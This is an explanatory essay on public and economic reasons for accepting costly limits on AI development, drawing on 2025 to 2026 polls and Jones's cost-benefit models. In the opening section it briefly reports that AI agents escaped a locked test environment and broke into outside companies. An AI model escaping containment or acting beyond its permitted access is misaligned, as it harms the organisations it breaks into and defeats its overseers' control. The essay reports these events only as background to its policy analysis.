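# Why people would accept costly constraints on AI development

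## What it means to accept a constraint on AI

A constraint on AI is any rule, agreement or company decision that slows, conditions or forbids some AI development. Supporters want to make serious harm from AI less likely, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Many people who worry about these harms also expect AI to bring new medicines, economic growth and an advantage over rival countries, so an effective constraint would mean delaying or giving up some of those benefits. Researchers know more about how people respond to such sacrifices in climate policy, epidemics and war than in AI. The public, whose votes shape the law, and the staff of frontier AI companies have much of the influence over which constraints are adopted. Frontier AI companies are the few firms that develop the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, which makes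 ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

For years the companies put off the question of constraints. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of its plans, OpenAI wrote that limits on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point". That changed in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and did so again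 in September. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in November he announced that his company had delayed training its next model.

### Testing, slowdowns, pauses and bans

Mandatory testing is the mildest constraint now being proposed. A developer must let a government agency or a licensed outsider examine a model, and the authority can block a model it finds too dangerous. If the model passes, the developer has paid some fees and been delayed by a few weeks.

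A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

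A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of development, and a ban permanently forbids a kind of system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put both into one bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would stop until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules, so the pause has a condition for ending but no date. The bill would also permanently outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A voter who approves of banning "superintelligence" may be picturing something much more remote.

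The four kinds of constraint overlap in practice. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his company's delay is a small pause. The company held back only the first and most expensive stage of training, for at least six weeks, while smaller research runs continued. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies be required to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This proposal is harder still to classify, because it is a test if the safeguards are ready but an indefinite pause if nobody can build them.

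The number of developers a constraint binds matters as much as its strictness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei's objection about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. It would be fair to ask survey respondents the same question.

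### Who pays and who gains

Some of the people harmed by a delay in AI development would never know it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would harm people who fall ill too early to get a cure they would otherwise have had. Nobody could identify them beforehand, and few of them would trace their loss to a rule about AI training. The size of this harm depends on Amodei's forecast, and he has a commercial interest in AI. Slower economic growth would affect far more people, but each would lose less, and some would lose nothing. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* includes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who said his main worry about AI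 was losing his job. A delay could give him more years of pay.

If a constraint shrinks a country's lead in AI, its citizens bear the loss and its rivals benefit. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company waited six weeks, the country would lose about a tenth to a quarter of such a lead. If only one company waited, the country would lose little, but the company would lose ground to American competitors who are a few months away at most. People in Brazil or Kenya have no lead to lose, though they would also wait longer for the delayed medicines.

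Accepting a constraint can also mean losing money. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Lost revenue affects staff through their pay and shares, and a much wider public through the stock market. Axios estimates that about a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on AI. Slowdown pledges also unsettled some of the startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

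None of this showed in Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. But an index provider added the company to its global indexes that day, which required some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing.

A constraint is meant to lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including people who gave up nothing. Some critics suspect that it would also benefit particular companies. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown suits the leading companies because each new model costs more than the last, as UA.News reports in *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制* ("A six-week pause and a 'ceiling'"). Other critics speak of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Common Dreams quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover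 and Nathan Sheffield, who fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" under Amodei's plan. The economist Alex Tabarrok is skeptical of the capture argument because business tends to lose influence over an issue as the public starts to care about it. Whoever is right, people who think that those asking them for sacrifice will profit from it have a reason to refuse, even if they take the risk seriously.

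### Four levels of acceptance

"People accept a pause" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

1. Approval in the abstract: a person favours the constraint when nobody has mentioned a cost.
2. Approval with the cost stated: she still favours it after hearing a definite price.
3. A costly act: she gives up money, work, status or convenience for the sake of the constraint.
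4. Continued acceptance: she goes on supporting it after the cost has arrived in her own life.

Ruth, an invented voter, keeps the books for a small building firm. An AI tool drafts her invoices and chases late payers, which saves her about five hours a week. A pollster calls and asks whether the government should pause advanced AI development until it is safe, and Ruth says yes. The pollster adds that the proposed law would also require companies to get federal approval for the advanced models they offer, and that tools like hers might be unavailable for some months. Ruth thinks about it and says yes again. Her second answer is stronger evidence that she would accept the constraint, because she has at least considered what she might lose. Both answers are still only stated support, meaning approval given in a survey, where saying yes does not take the tool away.

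In November she votes for the candidate who promised to pause AI development. Whether this is a sacrifice depends on what else she gave up. Voting takes half an hour, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so she can support the pause without expecting her vote to cause what she would lose under it. If she preferred the other candidate on taxes and schools, she has given something up. Cancelling her AI tool before any law required it, or giving a day's wages to the campaign, would be a clearer sacrifice.

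The law passes, and the supplier withdraws the tool while it waits for approval. Eight weeks later, Ruth is doing invoices herself on Thursday evenings. She may still think the pause is right, or she may want an exception for bookkeeping software, or she may want the law repealed. What she said or did earlier doesn't tell us which. Her neighbour, who opposed the pause from the start, may find the extra work bearable and drop his objection, so people don't have to go through these levels in order.

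Ruth loses her tool in the story only because the invented law also covers models already in use. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the real bill would require federal approval before deployment. A pause on development alone would let Ruth keep her tool. She would miss out on a better one that was never released, and she might not notice. Such a pause could stay popular for years even if nobody had accepted much of a loss.

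Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is a real counterpart to Ruth. She uses AI to write assignments and help with tests, and she told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that she is frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating it. Her approval of regulation, however strong, is abstract, because she did not say what she would give up for the rules she wants and has not yet had to give up anything.

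The same levels apply to companies. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which would make it a costly act. But outsiders can count a company's act as costly only if they can see what it gave up. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the day the run begins.

### Accepting, wanting, obeying and giving up

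In policy, accepting a constraint means judging its burdens tolerable and not working against it when one could. It doesn't require wanting the constraint. Ruth might have preferred mandatory testing to a pause and still accept the pause, because an elected legislature chose it and she thinks the burden is fair. People can also want a constraint without accepting any actual one, as when someone favors slower AI development but opposes every bill that would slow it. Amodei wants a slowdown and rejects a pause, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His rejection of a pause therefore depends on his belief about the risk and would change if that belief did.

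Obedience depends on what a person does. An engineer who stops a training run because he fears prison has obeyed the law, whatever he thinks of it. Ruth could sincerely support the pause and still disobey it by using a foreign chatbot on her phone when the invoices pile up.

Resignation is the easiest of these to mistake for acceptance, because people don't protest in either case. Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI's advance, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People can feel the same about a restriction. One way to tell the attitudes apart is to see what people do when circumstances change. Someone who merely obeyed goes back to the old behaviour if the penalty disappears, and someone who was resigned may join a campaign for repeal if it could succeed, but someone who accepts the constraint does neither.

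### What surveys, conjoint experiments and laboratory games can show

Asking a representative sample the same question shows how many people approve of a proposal as worded, and how approval differs by party, age or income. If a random half of the sample gets a version that mentions a cost, pollsters can also measure how much the cost reduces support. What the answers mean depends on the wording. Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing "too fast", but that is a judgement about speed and does not commit them to supporting a rule. Survey answers also don't show what people would do once they had to bear the cost.

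In a conjoint experiment people choose between packages whose features vary at random. One package might be a six-month pause that binds only American companies and costs each household $100 a year; the other might be mandatory testing that binds China too and costs $300. Each respondent makes several such choices. Because chance decides which features appear together, the researcher can compare how often people choose packages with a feature and packages without it:

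effect of a feature = share chosen when it is present − share chosen when it is absent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people pick 58% of the packages that bind China and 42% of those that do not, so binding China adds 16 points. If an extra $200 a year takes away 16 points, the two roughly cancel out, and the researcher has learned something about how people weigh them without asking anyone to name a sum. The 58% does not mean that 58% of people support such a package, because respondents usually have to pick one of the two even if they dislike both. Respondents also don't actually pay the money, so the method can only measure approval when the cost is stated.

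Laboratory games use real money. In a public goods game, giving to a common pool benefits the group but costs the giver. Four players might each receive $10 and decide in private how much to put in. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who gives *g* dollars ends with

10 − *g* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together)

Suppose four people have $10 each, and every dollar one of them gives to a shared fund returns 40 cents to each of the four, or $1.60 in total. If all four give everything, each leaves with $16. If one keeps his $10 while the others give theirs, he leaves with $22 and they each leave with $12. A company that goes on training AI while its competitors wait is in much the same position as the person who keeps his $10.

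An experimenter can find out what causes players to give more by changing what they know about one another, or which group they think they belong to. Repeated rounds show whether players keep giving after somebody has taken advantage of them. Games can therefore measure costly acts and, at a stretch, something like continued acceptance. However, the stakes are a few dollars among strangers, and the players can see what the pool paid out, whereas someone who gives up income to make an AI catastrophe less likely may never learn whether it made any difference.

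## How much public support remains when slower progress is the price

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and when pollsters ask them to choose between safety rules and faster progress, most choose the rules. This is stronger evidence of support than answers to questions that leave out the tradeoff. But pollsters usually describe the tradeoff in a single phrase, such as "even if it slows innovation", so respondents have to guess how long the delay would last and what they would go without.

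### Questions that name no cost

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC polling centre asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said it was too fast, about a quarter said it was right and 8% said it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% against 54%).

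Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, for February. Between the two surveys, AI agents broke into outside companies and OpenAI paused training, but most of the unease seems to predate these incidents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people say they were not sure and 16% did.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS in mid-September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Most respondents also thought that the United States needs AI to be competitive and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. These answers don't show which they would give up if they had to choose between slower development and the breakthroughs.

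Specific rules can be even more popular than a slower pace. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults would require companies to publish the results of their safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Some of that nine-point gap may exist because blocking a system could deprive people of a product they wanted, while most people would notice no loss from the publication of test results. The two proposals also differ in other ways.

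### Questions that set safety against speed

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. In the poll, 80% of Americans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. Majorities of both parties chose the rules. This support was not simply opposition to AI, since 79% of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

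Three other pollsters have offered Americans a similar choice. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a 2025 Harris survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports one by Change Research, and *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports the most recent result, from Rutgers University.

| Source and date of poll | Cautious answer | Faster answer | Result |
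|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Maintain safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| The Daily Beast, 2025 | Companies should get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules to promote innovation, even if risk rises | 62% to 20% |
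| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

The cautious answer got the most support in every poll, but its share varied by 21 points, probably in part because of wording. Gallup's cautious answer was to "maintain" rules, so respondents could choose it without asking for anything new, whereas Change Research and Rutgers asked about strict rules. Gallup's faster answer was also hard to like because it combined the greatest possible speed with weaker data security. Harris's two figures add up to 100%, so respondents with no opinion seem to have had to choose one of the two answers.

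These four polls show that a majority still supports rules on AI after hearing that they might slow it down, although Rutgers only hints at the slowdown. They don't show how many people would have supported the rules if there were no slowdown. Comparing these results with the 64% who call AI development too fast doesn't answer that question. Gallup's figure is 16 points higher, so the comparison would imply that people like rules more when they have a drawback, which makes no sense. Measuring the loss of support would take a split sample in which only half the respondents are told about the slowdown.

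Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarizes the results without giving a new figure for the choice between rules and speed, but it reports that Americans had become less optimistic about what AI would do for jobs, productivity and the economy. Support for the rules may well have grown, because people who expect less from AI have less to lose from a delay, but this is a guess.

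### When a milder rule is on offer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Another option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last only until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the standards to this ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

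Support for a pause was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was standards. If nearly everyone who preferred the pause to standards also preferred it to no regulation, then about two-thirds of the pause's supporters switched when offered the milder rule. Support for a ban on local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with safety requirements and job protections.

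The standards would have made companies guard against extreme risks, such as AI helping to build bioweapons, without forbidding more powerful models, so a voter could expect to be safer and still get the new models. The 78% is good evidence that people want rules, but weaker evidence that they would give something up for them. The institute says it paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, and that the costs it mentioned included slower innovation. Even so, the objection to leaving AI unregulated was probably easier to understand than the objection to standards.

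Like Ruth, a voter can prefer standards and still accept a pause. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked about each approach separately. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports on 2,000 interviews conducted in late September and October that year. Just under two-thirds of people supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Together with the institute's paired questions, this suggests that many Americans would accept a pause but few would pick it first.

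Bryson Gillette also asked about the benefits of "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that work independently and perform as well as skilled professionals. Eighty-three percent of respondents said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. So respondents had some idea of what a pause might postpone, but they could support one without saying how many years they would wait for a cure.

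### Who paid for the polls

The sponsors of the last two surveys both campaign on the issue. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes the AI Policy Institute as favouring cautious AI deployment, and AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization". A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses which alternatives people see. But Gallup's partner had no obvious interest in slower AI, and Gallup's 80% to 9% result is about as lopsided as anything the campaigners found.

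How respondents were recruited is a bigger worry with the AI Policy Institute's poll, which drew its sample from online panels that people volunteer to join. It found that voters under 35 were the least concerned about AI (41%) and voters over 65 the most (73%). Two polls that sampled at random found the opposite pattern. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of people under 30 in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 thought AI was bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over.

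The mismatch may arise because the institute surveyed likely voters in June, while the others surveyed all adults in the autumn. In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and it says the results were close. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to trust the differences between the institute's own results more than the exact percentages, because the same people answered every question.

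### The 2023 pause letter and the effect of wording

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and within weeks pollsters were asking the public about the idea. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58 to 61% in support and 19 to 23% opposed. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, then put a more neutral question to 2,444 adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, rather than more than 1,000 as in one YouGov version, and that others disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

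Elsey and Moss think their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The counterargument alone probably does not explain it, since one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and 60% of respondents were still in favour.

Support varied much more across other pause questions from that year. AI Impacts lists one about a "legally enforced pause" that 49% supported, and another about a six-month pause that 80% supported strongly or somewhat. Opposition stayed between 19% and 25% in all the pause questions on the list, so the wording seems to have shifted people between support and having no view. Perhaps a third of the public had no firm opinion about a pause, so a campaign that emphasized the costs would have had many people to try to persuade.

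Offering a middle answer can affect poll results as much as the description of the proposal does. When the research firm Public First let Americans choose the current pace in 2023, 39% did, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. That same year, an AI Policy Institute question asked people to choose between a statement for slowing down and one for speeding up, and 72% preferred slowing down. AP-NORC's 2026 question included a middle answer and 64% still said "too fast", so the present unease does not depend on leaving that answer out.

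### From the polls to "the public would accept the cost"

A supporter of a slowdown could use these polls to argue that the public would accept what it costs. The argument needs four premises:

1. Most people prefer safety rules to faster AI progress when they have to choose.
2. When they choose, they have in mind the losses that a real constraint would bring them.
3. Their answers express opinions they already hold, and would be much the same if the pollster had put the question differently.
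4. They care enough about AI safety to keep this preference when a constraint threatens something else they want.

The preference for safety rules is about as well established as anything in AI polling, and better supported than the other premises. It appears in surveys by Gallup, Change Research and the AI Policy Institute, and in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, where 8 in 10 voters chose careful development over staying ahead of countries like China.

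#### Vague costs

"Even if AI develops more slowly" describes a drawback only for people who want AI to develop quickly. Slower development is no sacrifice for someone like Theusch, the truck driver, and the majority who already think AI is moving too fast would see it as an improvement. Many people also expect little benefit from AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 13% saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs and 20% saw a big chance of it making people more productive, while 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, The Pulse of NH reports.

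If people are right that they would lose little, they would easily accept a slowdown, and the vague question would do no harm. But half of the respondents in the same poll said that AI was good for them personally. Some of them would miss a tool they use at work, and others might find that their retirement savings depended on AI companies' shares. The phrase "slower innovation" does not bring either loss to mind. Researchers in Australia came closer to specifying what people would give up when they asked them to trade delay against risk.

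#### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, especially if they have not thought about the subject. The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures on the three proposals it tested with agree-or-disagree questions. These included a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted, and a requirement that companies not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which 82% supported. Its eight other questions about federal oversight got between 59% and 78%. Agreement bias may explain some of the gap, but an off switch may also be more popular than a review process.

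The 82% is especially doubtful as evidence of overwhelming support for a conditional pause, because only 21% of the same voters chose a temporary ban when the alternative was standards. The two proposals differ, since AI can become more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but not by enough to expect a 61-point gap. Most of the gap probably comes from the milder option in the second question, and some may come from people's tendency to agree with what a survey proposes.

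Bryson Gillette's poll shows the problem more directly. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both. They may have been inclined to agree with any proposal, in a hurry, or unsure what the terms meant.

Agreement bias cannot explain Gallup's 80% to 9% result, because both answers were statements a person could agree with. But forced choices have another weakness, because people will pick a side on a question they have never considered. Elsey and Moss warned in 2023 that surveys on AI might be collecting such "pseudo-opinions". The subject is more familiar now, but probably few people have thought about how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety.

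#### The low rank of AI among voters' priorities

AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue in 2023. Elsey and Moss found that 72% worried about it little or not at all in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Given these figures, a voter could sincerely prefer safety rules but forget about them when choosing a candidate, or stop supporting them once they threatened her income.

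That evidence is three years old, and concern has grown. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. However, people who are very worried about AI may still worry more about other things, such as rent. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show where they would rank it themselves.

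A constraint on AI could survive even if voters consider the issue a low priority. If the drawbacks were small and spread out, people who rarely think about AI might not notice them. Visible drawbacks are a greater threat to support, because voters then have to weigh something they care about every day against a risk they think about only occasionally.

She would also know which politicians supported the rules and which opposed them, information that pollsters usually leave out. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, Republicans were the more confident party, at 56% to the Democrats' 44%, while the national figure had barely changed. Most Republicans chose safety rules when Gallup described them without naming a sponsor. Some might choose differently if the same rules came in a bill from Bernie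 Sanders and a Republican president opposed it.

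## How large a sacrifice the risk would justify, and what people say they would accept

The American polls don't show how long people would wait for AI, or how much safer the wait would have to make them. Economists have tried to calculate how large a sacrifice the danger would justify, using the method governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By their figures, even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would justify large sacrifices from people who care only about their own lives. But the size of the justified sacrifice depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk and how much AI would improve people's health.

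### How economists price a risk of death

People often accept small risks of death for money, for example when they take a better-paid job on a building site, though hardly anyone would agree to die for any sum. Economists use such choices to estimate how much people value a reduction in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows in advance whose life the money would save.

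American agencies use roughly this figure when they assess road safety and pollution rules. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied it to AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, multiplied it by a 1% risk of extinction:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

A payment of $100,000 is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. But the payment protects all the years a person has left, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP. He uses a 1% risk as his benchmark, which many specialists would call low. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

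The weakest part of this estimate is the extrapolation from tiny risks to large ones. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk might be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. The $100,000 figure suggests that a large sacrifice is justified, but it doesn't show that people would pay that much.

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues put the justified payment at 28% of GDP.

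The comparison with the pandemic is a weaker guide to what people would accept. People who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own chance of infection, but they can't make themselves safer from an AI catastrophe by doing without a new model. They could also see that the virus was already killing people.

### What the money buys

The $100,000 would be worth paying only if it removed the whole risk. In Jones's fuller model, a person divides her income between consumption and safety before a single moment of danger. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

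*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining years of life are valued at $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers low, and a 1% risk, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the average American should spend about 1.8% of her income.

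His main estimate is much higher. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Nobody knows whether those assumptions are right, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. For example, if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, even the first dollar would do too little good to be worth spending.

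Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. In an October 2025 talk, he made the more modest claim that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify.

These estimates cover spending to make AI safer, on the assumption that companies will develop it. Delaying development can also improve safety, but only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. If Anthropic waits six weeks and a competitor trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay hurts customers and shareholders but barely reduces the risk.

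### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had asked the more basic question of whether to use a dangerous AI at all. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, but every year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Jones says he made up the 1% to show how the tradeoff works.

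When they should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. A fourth television adds less to a person's life than the first did, and economists measure how quickly this happens with a number called γ (gamma). They write the well-being that a person gets from consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being climbs towards a ceiling at *ū*, and no amount of wealth can lift it higher. If γ is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, the ceiling disappears, and each doubling of consumption adds as much as the one before.

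If one more year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, it is a good bargain as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption at $40,000 a year. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because they gain less from more goods and have more to lose by dying, and they should stop AI development when it reaches ten.

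When γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before people should stop. This takes 40 years, and the yearly risks add up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. When γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years and a risk of about 2%. If AI were twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, people should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth more than that, so they should never start, whatever the value of γ.

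Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI, and calculates the largest risk worth accepting. He also allows for the possibility that AI cures diseases and halves the annual death rate, from 1% to 0.5%.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Largest acceptable risk if the death rate stays the same | Largest acceptable risk if AI halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
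| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the slides for his October talk, Jones (2025) puts the limit at "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but this matches his table only when γ is 3. Even unlimited wealth would raise the limit to only 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3, because of the ceiling on well-being.

Better health matters so much because it isn't subject to that ceiling. A person who faces a 1% risk of death every year can expect to live another 100 years, and at 0.5% she can expect 200. Jones discounts future years by 1% annually, which shrinks these figures to 50 and about 67. If she cared only about the length of her life, she should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death to get the lower annual risk, since three-quarters of 67 is 50. The extra consumption accounts for the few points above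 25% in the table. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is could reasonably disagree about a constraint if one of them, like Amodei, expects AI to cure most diseases soon.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach conclusions similar to Jones's about a wider range of disasters, including one in which AI takes control and people die out only later. They find that a planner who wanted the best for humanity would give up a great deal to lower even a small risk of extinction. If she couldn't lower it to zero, she might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. As in Jones's model, this preference can reverse if well-being has no ceiling, though she would still give up a lot for safety. This agreement supports Jones's conclusions only modestly, because both analyses make similar assumptions about what people value.

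Fear of extinction could also weaken the case for accepting a sacrifice. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who recognise that humanity may die out have a reason to discount the future more heavily, which makes protecting it seem less worthwhile.

### Ten years' delay for a smaller risk

Jones's model of growth and extinction compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it, although he notes that waiting until it is safer may be best. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians about such a delay (summarised in Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. About half would not accept a 1% risk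 of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the ten-year delay lowers each person's risk of dying by 4.5 percentage points. By the $10 million standard (an American figure, applied here to Australians), that is worth $450,000 a person, or $45,000 for each year of delay. But Noetel's article doesn't define the word. Queensland researchers also took part in a study of 272 experts that counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000.

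| People killed in the catastrophe | Value of the lower risk, per person | Value per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $450,000 | $45,000 |
| One person in ten | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| One million | about $56 | about $6 |

The table counts only each person's own chance of dying. It leaves out economic damage, grief and concern for strangers, all of which would matter in a disaster that killed a million people.

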